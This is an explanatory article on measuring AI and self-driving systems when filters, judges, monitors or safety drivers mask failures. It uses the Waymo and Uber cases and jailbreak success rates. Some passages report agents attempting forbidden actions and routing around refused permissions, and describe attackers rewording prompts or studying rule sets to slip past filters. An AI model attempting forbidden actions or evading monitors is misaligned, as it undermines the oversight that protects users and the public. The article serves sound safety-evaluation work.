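# Evaluating AI systems whose safety measures stay active during testing

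## What a test measures when the safeguards are on

A safety evaluation estimates how often an AI system does something harmful. Testers run the system on a set of inputs, such as questions, tasks or stretches of road, and count the failures. The systems people use usually combine a model with safeguards, which are measures that stop or soften unsafe outputs or actions. Safeguards include refusals learned in training, filters on input or output, permission checks on the model's tools, monitors that can halt a run, and human supervisors who can take over.

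A test run with safeguards on measures the system and its safeguards together. If a filter deletes a harmful answer, the answer reaches nobody and isn't counted. This is called masking, where a safeguard hides the system's failures by preventing their effects. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the same system would behave if the filter crashed, an attacker got around it, or someone switched it off to save money.

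Surgeons and chemical engineers met versions of the problem long before AI developers did, and much of the arithmetic comes from them.

### One model behind one filter

A chatbot might have a single filter that checks each answer and withholds any it classifies as dangerous. Someone who asks how risky this chatbot is could want any of three numbers, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test | Result |
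|---|---|---|
| How risky is the product as its users meet it? | Run the whole assembly with the filter on | Protected failure rate: the share of test cases that end in failure while the safeguards are on |
| How risky is it if the filter fails? | Run the same model on the same inputs with the filter off | Unprotected failure rate: the share that would end in failure with a named safeguard, or all of them, off |
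| How well does the filter work? | Give the filter outputs that are known to be unsafe and count those it lets through | Miss rate: the share of unsafe outputs or actions that the safeguard fails to stop |

"Unprotected" means only that particular safeguards are off. With its filter off, the chatbot still has whatever refusals its training gave it, so anyone reporting a filter-off result needs to state what was off and what stayed on. Using a number from one row of the table to answer the question in another leads to mistakes, which is one reason *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers to publish results from both before and after the safeguards go on.

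### How the three numbers fit together

For a failure to reach a user of the chatbot, the model has to produce something unsafe and the filter has to miss it. The chance of both is the chance that the model produces something unsafe, multiplied by the chance that the filter misses an unsafe output once there is one:

$$\text{protected failure rate} = \text{unprotected failure rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

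Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to 10% of the test inputs and the filter misses 2% of unsafe answers. On 10,000 inputs, the model produces 1,000 unsafe answers, the filter stops 980, and 20 get through. The failure rate with the filter on is 0.2%, or one expected failure in 500 tests.

Process-safety engineers do the same multiplication when they decide whether a plant has enough protection. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes layer of protection analysis, in which the analyst takes how often a hazardous event would occur with no protection and multiplies it by the probability that each protective layer fails when called on. The paper's worked example is a petrol storage tank. An operator lines up the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, and the site does 50 fillings a year, so this error alone could cause an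 overfill about once in four years. There are three protective layers (an alarm, a second operator's check and an automatic trip), and each fails one time in ten, which reduces the rate to one overfill from this cause in 4,000 years. The site's accident record would stay clean for generations while operators kept making the mistake every four years or so. The figures are illustrative, but they show how safeguards can mask an error rate, which can be seen only by counting the errors themselves.

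The protected rate equals the unprotected rate times the safeguards' miss rate only under conditions that real tests often break. One is that both rates refer to the same cases. A miss rate measured on one collection of unsafe outputs can be very different on another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a set of 174 pattern-matching rules that screens the proposed actions of software agents. The rules missed 6.2% of the actions they should have blocked on the benchmark used to tune them, and 52.9% on a separate collection about cloud infrastructure, which they did not target. If an agent's unprotected rate were 10% on both collections, its protected rate behind these rules would be about 0.6% on the first and 5.3% on the second.

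Smaller changes to the setup can also affect how a safeguard performs. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved documents to the prompt reversed the verdicts of filters on user queries in around 14% of cases on average, about as often for safe queries as for unsafe ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested one guardrail on six models and found that their safety scores rose by between 2.8 and 7.7 points. Some of that spread may only reflect how many failures each model had to begin with, but a developer still can't assume that a guardrail will improve one model as much as it improved another.

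An instruction can also get past a filter without causing harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which studies guardrails for robots, therefore measures both how often a malicious instruction gets past the guardrail and how often the harmful result occurs. The second number is typically lower, because a robot may accept a malicious instruction and then fail to carry it out. The multiplication holds only if the miss rate is the share of would-be harms that get through. A miss rate computed over every suspicious instruction measures something slightly different, because it includes instructions the robot could never have carried out.

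### What 500 clean tests leave open

At a protected rate of 0.2%, a tester who runs 500 cases should expect one failure on average. The chance of seeing none is 0.998^500, or about 37%. More than a third of such evaluations would therefore find no failures, even though the model behind the filter gives an unsafe answer one time in ten.

A system can pass every test and still have a true failure rate above zero. If the failure rate with safeguards on is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations to use this formula. They credit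 it to Hanley and recommend it for *n* above 30. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the exact version to AI benchmarks and finds that the upper limit is 0.57% after no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and 0.14% after none in 2,100.

For 500 protected tests, the bound on the protected rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. Dividing this by the 2% miss rate gives a bound of 30% for the model itself. A perfect score on 500 protected tests is therefore compatible with a model that produces something unsafe in up to three cases out of ten.

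The better the filter, the weaker the evidence that clean tests give about the model behind it. With no filter, 500 clean tests cap the unprotected rate at 0.6%. A poor filter raises this cap only a little. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a guardrail built by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of unsafe actions. With that guardrail missing the other 52%, 500 clean tests would cap the unprotected rate at about 1.2%. With a filter that misses 10%, the cap is 6%. Once the miss rate falls to 0.6% or lower, 500 clean tests can't rule out any unprotected rate, even 100%.

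The lower a filter's miss rate, the more prompts a tester needs, in inverse proportion. Kaur calculates that 298 prompts are enough to keep below 5% the chance that a model with a true harm rate of 1% produces no harmful responses during the test. With a filter that misses 2% of harmful responses, the measured harm rate falls to 0.02%, and the tester needs about 15,000 prompts for the same assurance. A tester who only wants to know the unprotected rate can use one-fiftieth as many prompts by switching the filter off.

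The calculation above treats the filter's 2% miss rate as known, but it almost never is. Suppose it came from a trial in which the filter missed 2 of 100 unsafe answers. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate then runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At the top of that range, the cap on the unprotected rate is about 9%; at the bottom, the test sets no cap. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an upper 95% bound that looks cautious by itself can backfire when used in a further calculation. They recommend stating prior beliefs about each quantity openly and carrying the full range of uncertainty through to the end. The 30% figure is best read as showing how little a clean protected test excludes, not as an estimate of how bad the model is.

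Test cases also tend to come in families, which further weakens the evidence. Benchmark authors write a template and then paraphrase it, so a filter or model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. A standard correction, which Kaur uses, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 500 prompts count as about 147 independent ones. The bound on the protected rate then rises to about 2%. Dividing that by a 2% miss rate gives about 100%, so the test no longer limits the unprotected rate. Kaur calls the correction a first-order heuristic, but related prompts clearly provide less evidence than independent ones. The reduction is even larger for a human expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous reply, because Kaur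 counts them all as one trial.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, advises checking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports zero events, which sample size alone can't show. An evaluation that records only what came out of the filter is not a thorough search, because the filter has already removed most of what there was to find.

### Filters that miss the same cases

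Developers usually stack several safeguards, and their combined miss rate depends on how much their misses overlap. Two filters that each miss 10% of unsafe answers could jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 10%. If each filter catches everything the other misses, they jointly miss nothing. If they fail independently, their miss rates can be multiplied, and they jointly miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same answers, they jointly miss 10%, and one of them is redundant.

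The range of possible probabilities that all the safeguards fail together widens quickly as more are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Yang's measurements show where some real filters fall between those extremes. The test material included 560 agent actions that a sound gate should block, such as deleting a production database. The gates that screened them were the rule set already described, which matches patterns in the text of an action, and judges, which are language models that read the action and return a verdict.

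| Pair of gates | Each misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the two judges' individual miss rates understates their joint miss rate almost fivefold. If the agent fails 10% of the time without protection, the combined system fails in about 0.52% of cases, rather than the 0.11% calculated by multiplication. Adding a judge from a different company didn't clearly help. Some of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for any judge, but Yang's estimate of that share ranges from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured.

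The near-perfect match for the rule set needs some caution because it rests on seven joint misses. Yang says the data fail to show coupling, which is weaker than showing independence. Also, nobody was trying to get past the gates. An attacker who studies the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it.

The same study shows why it is risky to choose safeguards by their individual scores. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action as missed unless a gate blocked it outright. But when the pack was added to stacks that combined the original rules with three judges, the stacks caught no additional actions, because the judges were already stopping everything the pack newly caught.

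Chemical engineers handle this problem by limiting which safeguards count in a risk estimate. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an independent protection layer as one that can stop the accident regardless of what caused it and what any other layer does. In Chambers's tank example, the high-level alarm is normally assumed to fail one time in ten, but it relies on the tank's level gauge. If the accident starts because that gauge sticks, the analyst sets the alarm's failure probability to 1, since the same fault disables the alarm. The estimated accident frequency from that cause is then ten times higher than it would be with the usual one-in-ten figure. The same reasoning may also apply when a language model is judged by a second copy of itself.

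Overlap also distorts the reverse calculation, which estimates the model's unprotected failure rate from tests run with the filters on. If 500 tests behind two filters that each miss 10% produce no failures, the upper bound on the unprotected rate is 60% if the filters miss independently and 6% if they miss exactly the same cases. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the product look safer than it is and can make the underlying model look worse than the results justify.

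### Runs that a monitor cuts short

A tester can save and read the answers that a chatbot's filter deletes. Agents that act over many steps are harder to test, because when a monitor halts a run partway, nobody finds out how it would have ended. Statisticians call this loss of information censoring, which occurs when something stops or alters a run before its outcome can be seen.

Suppose a monitor stops 20 of an agent's 100 runs, and 4 of the 80 that finish end in failure. From these data alone, we can conclude only that the failure rate without the monitor is between 4% and 24%. It is 4% if every stopped run would have ended well, and 24% if every one would have failed. In general, with *f* observed failures and *s* stopped runs out of *n*, the rate lies between *f*/*n* and (*f* + *s*)/*n*.

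Two shortcuts give a single number, but each relies on an assumption about the stopped runs. Reporting 4% assumes the monitor was wrong every time it stopped a run. Dropping the stopped runs and reporting 4 out of 80, or 5%, assumes they would have failed about as often as the others, which is hard to believe because the monitor stopped them for looking dangerous. The range from 4% to 24% covers only the uncertainty about what the stopped runs would have done. With just 100 runs there is also sampling error, and exact 95% intervals around the two ends widen the range to roughly 1% to 34%.

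A tester can narrow the range by learning more about the stopped runs. For example, the tester could choose 10 of the 20 at random and let them continue inside outer containment, meaning barriers around the test that stay in force when the safeguards inside it are relaxed. If 7 of the 10 fail, there are 11 known failures and 10 undecided runs, so the failure rate is between 11% and 21%. If the other 10 fail at the same rate as the sample, the estimate is 18%. Where letting a run continue would be too dangerous, a tester can still record what the agent was trying to do when the monitor stopped it. Attempts can be much more common than actions that take effect. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases, and they took effect in 41%.

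Safeguards that the tester doesn't control can remove data from a test. *RAIL Guard (2026)* scored outputs from four language models in six domains and counted those below a threshold on a responsible-AI scale as failures. It has no figures for GPT-5.2 on code or customer service because content filtering in the developer's interface left too few valid outputs to score. GPT-5.2's overall failure rate of 17.0%, the highest of the four, therefore covers only the other four domains. The other three models each failed most often on code. The data don't show what GPT-5.2's rate would have been across all six domains, and the overall ranking compares models scored on different sets of domains.

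A milder form of the same problem arises when a safeguard refers the decision to a person. One judge in Yang's study answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the best on the panel, if referrals count as catches, and an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. The right count depends on whether a human reviewer exists and what that reviewer would have done, and the study had no data on either. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions, and each reversal helped or hurt the judge that deferred most.

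### Taking a safeguard away

The direct way to find an unprotected rate is to remove the protection and test again. Two procedures fit that description, and they measure different things.

Ablation means testing the same system with one or more safeguards removed, to see what each contributes. RAIL Guard's experiment on tool use is an ablation that ran the same scenarios under four conditions, with 1,600 runs for each: no guardrail, a check on the agent's text only, a check on each tool call before execution, and that tool-call check plus a repair of the agent's plan. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests filters for Anthropic's Claude models against prompts from people trying to break them. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. With the refusal training, the figure was about 14%. Adding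 an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. These rates imply that the input filter misses about one attack in seven, and the output filter misses about one in four of those that remain. The output filter's miss rate could be quite different when it works alone, because the one-in-four figure covers only attacks that got past the input filter.

Withdrawal means removing a safeguard that the system or its users have been operating with, and measuring what follows. Unlike ablation, it depends on that history. A chatbot's users may have spent a year behind a filter and learned to trust whatever it lets through. If evaluators switch it off, users may go on trusting the answers, at least for a while, so that more of the unsafe ones end in harm. Or they may hear that the filter is gone and start checking. An ablation on a fixed set of prompts would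 give 10% in both situations, but the rate of actual harm after withdrawal could be higher or lower than that.

Turning a safeguard on or off can also change how the rest of the system behaves. An agent that is refused a permission may try another route, so a run with the permission check on can differ from one without it at every step after the refusal. A guardrail that inspects every movement of a robot takes time, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* points out that this can lower the rate at which the robot receives commands. Without the guardrail the robot responds faster, which might prevent some accidents and cause others. When a safeguard is built into the model, there may be nothing to remove. Bowen and colleagues note that developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal together, so no earlier version without the refusals exists. Developers then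 have to build a helpful-only model to test without refusals, and that is strictly speaking a different model.

Subtracting the rate measured with a filter on from the rate measured with it off gives the filter's contribution only if the filter acts after the model has finished, both tests use the same inputs, and neither the model nor the users can react to the filter. Under those conditions, a drop from 10% to 0.2% means the filter contributed 9.8 percentage points. If the model or the users do react, the difference also includes the effects of their changed behavior.

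Stacked safeguards can also mislead testers even when nothing reacts. The two filters described earlier, which miss exactly the same 10% of unsafe answers, are an example. If the model's unprotected failure rate is 10%, the rate is 1% with both filters on and still 1% with either one removed. A tester who removes one filter at a time will conclude that neither does anything, and a manager who reads the result may cancel both, which raises the rate to 10%. Testing with all safeguards off, as well as with each one off in turn, reveals the problem.

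### The unprotected rate is not the product's risk

The opposite mistake is to report a filter-off result as the danger of the product. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers 10% of the time with its filter off, and the filter stops 98% of those answers, users receive a dangerous answer 0.2% of the time. When people can reach the product only through the filter, 0.2% is the relevant figure for as long as the filter keeps blocking that share.

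Safety testers send dangerous requests on purpose, so even 0.2% isn't the chance that a given conversation goes wrong. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail shares, which readers easily mistake for probabilities of harm. They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and such requests made up about 0.05% of a large collection of real conversations. Its 2.2% failure rate in the test thus becomes a failure on roughly one query in 90,000 in real use.

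The same weighting applies to the chatbot. If one request in a thousand is the dangerous kind the testers used, about two requests in a million end in failure with the filter on, and about a hundred in a million with it off.

These averages describe ordinary users as a group. Someone determined to get a dangerous answer sends only dangerous requests and rewords them until one gets past the filter. The filter's miss rate on wordings chosen this way may be far above 2%. Once the attacker has a wording that always gets past the filter, the chance of an unsafe answer equals the model's own 10% rate for such requests, which the protected test did not measure.

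## Self-driving cars tested with a safety driver

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a trained safety driver in the driver's seat, who watches the road while the software drives and takes over if something looks wrong. If the software fails to brake for a truck and the safety driver brakes instead, the log shows a takeover and no crash. The crash count gives the protected failure rate, and the takeover censors the run.

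Removing the safety driver to test how the car drives alone would put other road users at risk. Developers have instead simulated the crashes that safety drivers may have prevented. Some removed their safety drivers once they judged the software ready.

### Why takeovers are a poor substitute for crashes

Takeovers are easy to count, but most don't prevent a crash. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues simulated what the robotaxi company's software would have done after each takeover in a year of testing. The simulations ended in contact in 29 cases, less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers, or one every 210 miles. Counting each takeover as a prevented crash would overstate the software's crash rate about a thousandfold.

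Companies also count different things. Schwall and colleagues include every event in which automated driving ends, while some California rules cover only certain safety-relevant takeovers. Companies also differ in when they expect drivers to take over. Waymo describes its drivers' safety-related takeovers as cautious ones, made to avoid a potential collision. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash discussed below, Uber expected its test drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The same software would probably produce more takeovers under Waymo's approach than under Uber's.

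### Simulating what the driver prevented

Counterfactual simulation is a computed estimate of what would have happened had the safeguard not stepped in. Waymo's version has five steps.

1. Engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with what its sensors recorded.
2. They let the driving software continue for a few seconds. Waymo used the version that was in the car at the time, because later versions had benefited from lessons learned from these same takeovers.
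3. They compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlap, they record no contact.
4. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would have reacted, given a response time and limits on braking and swerving.
5. If there is still contact, they estimate its severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle.

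The fourth step is needed because the recording shows how people reacted to the safety driver, and they might have reacted differently to the software. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing, takes over and drives on at the original speed, so the car behind never slows. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the recorded car behind drives through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

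### What Waymo's crash record left out

The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them with safety drivers in 2019. It also includes 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. During this time Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases, the safety driver took over and contact occurred only in simulation, for a total of 47.

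The paper divides these into 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The 29 include two real contacts that Waymo counted by their simulated outcomes. In both, the safety driver had already taken over, and the simulation showed that the software would have had a somewhat worse collision.

The cars had one real contact every 305,000 miles. Including simulated contacts raises the rate to one every 130,000 miles, so the crash record understated the contact rate by a factor of about 2.4. Excluding the one driverless collision, safety drivers failed to prevent 19 of the 46 real and simulated contacts, which implies a miss rate of about 41%.

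The safety drivers prevented some kinds of contact much more often than others:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Angled collisions, mostly with drivers who failed to yield, make up only one of the 18 actual contacts but 15 of the full 47.

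Many of the more serious collisions were also missing from the actual record. Of the 17 contacts that Waymo judged to carry at least a 10% chance of injury, 13 were simulated. Eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those were simulated. The rate of airbag crashes is about 0.5 per million miles counting only the actual ones, and 1.3 counting all eight. Waymo now puts the rate for human drivers on comparable Phoenix streets at 1.32. The 2019 software therefore looks more than twice as safe as a human driver on the actual record, but about average once the simulated crashes are included. Eight events are too few to settle the comparison, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles. The human benchmark also comes from police reports, which are a different kind of data.

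### How much the simulation depends on its assumptions

One of the five simulated airbag crashes involved a car coming the wrong way down a Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't react. If that driver had braked or swerved in time, there would have been no crash.

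Assumptions about other drivers can also remove crashes from a simulation. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another that brakes. A pilot run with the standard settings of a common driver model produced no collisions, because the simulated drivers kept very large gaps. The researchers had to vary the drivers from timid to aggressive to get realistic conditions. Waymo calibrated its models on real collisions and near-collisions, but in the published results each model gave only one response to a given situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver might have crashed where the simulated one didn't, and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses.

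The choice of takeovers to simulate can introduce another bias. Uber's drivers could label a takeover "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous or "Autonomy" if it wasn't, and a company that simulated only the critical ones would miss any danger its drivers had failed to recognize. Waymo avoided this problem by analyzing every takeover, but its estimate still depends on judging tens of thousands of harmless-looking cases correctly. If one in a thousand of the takeovers it judged harmless would have ended in contact, there would be about 29 more contacts, twice as many as the simulation found.

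The order of the steps could make such misses more likely. Waymo models other people's reactions only after finding that the recorded paths overlap. Suppose the safety driver brakes early and a driver in the next lane slows down in response. The recording includes that helpful reaction, even though the software might not have prompted it. If the paths don't overlap, the simulation records no contact and never reaches the step that would correct the mistake.

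Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Waymo's reaction models are proprietary. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests on a closed course to confirm that the simulated car behaves like the real one. Such tests can show whether the car brakes as predicted, but they provide little evidence of what the driver of another car would have done.

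The method also can't make up for too few miles. No crash with severe injuries occurred on the road or in the simulator, but by the rule of three from the previous section, zero in 6.1 million miles only limits the rate to about 0.5 per million. The 2019 data therefore could not rule out a rate five times Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix, which is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

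### Taking the safety driver out

Removing the safety driver gives the first direct look at what the software does without one. The only collision in the 65,000 driverless miles in Waymo's 2020 paper happened when another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The chance of at least one contact over that distance was about 39% at the simulated rate and about 18% at the rate seen with safety drivers, so a single collision isn't enough to determine which rate was right.

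Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers.

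The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that rates cars for safety, sorted the crash reports itself. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

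These results are strong evidence that the recent software drives well without a safety driver, but much weaker evidence about whether the 2019 simulations were accurate. In Phoenix, Waymo's driverless cars now have about 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, less than a quarter of the 1.3 that the earlier study estimated. The software may have improved that much, or the simulations may have included crashes that other drivers would have avoided. Changes in where and when the cars drive could also explain part of the drop.

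The 2019 study found no case, real or simulated, in which the car left the road or hit a fixed object. That finding has held up well: Waymo's driverless cars have since had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, where human drivers would have had 54. The rates at intersections differ much more. Angled airbag crashes, all but one of them simulated, occurred at a rate of about 0.8 per million miles in 2019. Driverless cars have had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.04 per million. The two categories don't match exactly, but such a large gap suggests that the cars improved greatly, the simulations were too pessimistic, or both.

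A proper test would simulate the takeovers of one software version and compare the result with that version's first few million driverless miles. The IIHS study can't provide this because it identifies 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under supervision and 64 in driverless operation, but doesn't give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate under supervision.

Other evidence suggests that supervised results don't predict driverless ones very well. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco. Supervised self-driving cars crashed about as often per mile as Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, and Cruise's more often. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and the supervised and driverless data came from different periods.

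Companies also choose when and where to remove the safety driver. They will usually start with the software and streets that had the best results under supervision, so driverless results can look better than they would if drivers were removed at random.

### Services that still carry human monitors

Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers in October 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. In Texas, Tesla started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars carrying human monitors, and began running a few without them in January 2026. By October 2026, at least 158 of its registered vehicles there were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals and so can't carry a conventional safety driver.

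Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers a period in which most of the cars still had safety monitors. Fortune (2026) set those 14 crashes against an estimated 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. The software's crash rate could be much higher without the monitors, but as Electrek pointed out early in the service, there are no data on how often they prevented a crash. Without takeover records, nobody outside Tesla can attempt the kind of simulation Waymo published.

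In July 2026, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means serious enough to set off an airbag, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.9 such incidents per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 2.32 per million miles, so Tesla's record at that point could not rule out a rate more than three times as high.

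By 18 October the robotaxi fleet had covered 5 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) without an injury or an airbag deployment, according to Tesla figures in *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9 injuries and 4 airbag crashes over that distance. These figures are much better evidence about the service as a whole than about the software alone. Their implications for the software depend on how many of those miles had a monitor in the car.

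Even an empty car may have a human safeguard. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes collisions that happened after remote operators took over, and notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take over. Any crashes the operators prevent are missing from the driverless crash record. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff give the software advice, which it can reject, and that they had not driven its cars remotely.

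Supervised cars can also have a worse record because they are given harder driving. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes eight Cybercab crashes, four in driverless service and four in tests with a driver aboard. The driverless cars were moving at no more than about 8 km/h and stayed off highways. The tests included highway driving at about 85 km/h, and both crashes that caused injuries happened in tests. Comparing the two groups directly would make it look as though removing the driver had made the car safer.

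### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving.

*Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported that Uber's stated reason was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB's final report adds that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's software did not replace the missing protection. If it could not prevent a collision within its normal braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow the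 car gradually, leaving the safety driver to handle the emergency.

Uber had weakened that safeguard too, by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show during the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before. It then delayed its response for one second, as designed, and sounded its alert with 0.2 seconds left.

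The earlier crash record gave little warning. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the fleet had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents under computer control, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Yet Uber had designed the software without considering that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, though its safety drivers said they routinely saw people do this.

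Volvo later simulated how its factory braking system would have responded, varying the woman's speed and direction across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so a real car might have hit her more often than 3 times in 20. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing.

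In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber had already changed the software in response to the accident, so the result shows that the changes worked in this case, but not how often the March version would have hit someone without a safety driver.

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber's engineers had moved their radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. Uber also went back to having two people in each car.

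## Medical warnings and payment filters that prevent the event they predict

Safety drivers decide for themselves when to take over from a self-driving car, but with many medical alerts and payment filters, the system's own prediction triggers the safeguard. A correct prediction can therefore prevent the event that would have confirmed it. For example, hospital software may warn that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is heading for septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. A doctor then gives fluids and drugs, and the patient doesn't go into shock. Similarly, when a payment company's software scores a card payment as probable fraud, it blocks the payment, so the cardholder never has a charge to dispute.

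After a medical warning, the hospital can still observe what happens to the patient, although treatment has changed the outcome. When a payment company blocks a payment, there is no outcome to observe.

### Why a useful alert can look worse

Suppose an alert system monitors 1,000 patients with sepsis and flags 100 of them. If clinicians act on the alerts, their treatment prevents three-quarters of the septic shock cases that would otherwise occur among the flagged patients.

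| Group | Patients | Shocks if nobody acts on the alert | Shocks if clinicians act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 35 |

The alert flags the same patients in both columns, and acting on it prevents shock in 45 people. But the share of flagged patients who go into shock falls from 60% to 15%, so most alerts now look false. The share of shocks that the alert flagged in advance falls from 75% to 43%. The AUC, a common summary of accuracy, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the event higher than one who doesn't, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Here it drops from 0.85 to 0.67.

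In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe this effect and warn that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. If the treatment were useless, the alert would keep its 60% figure.

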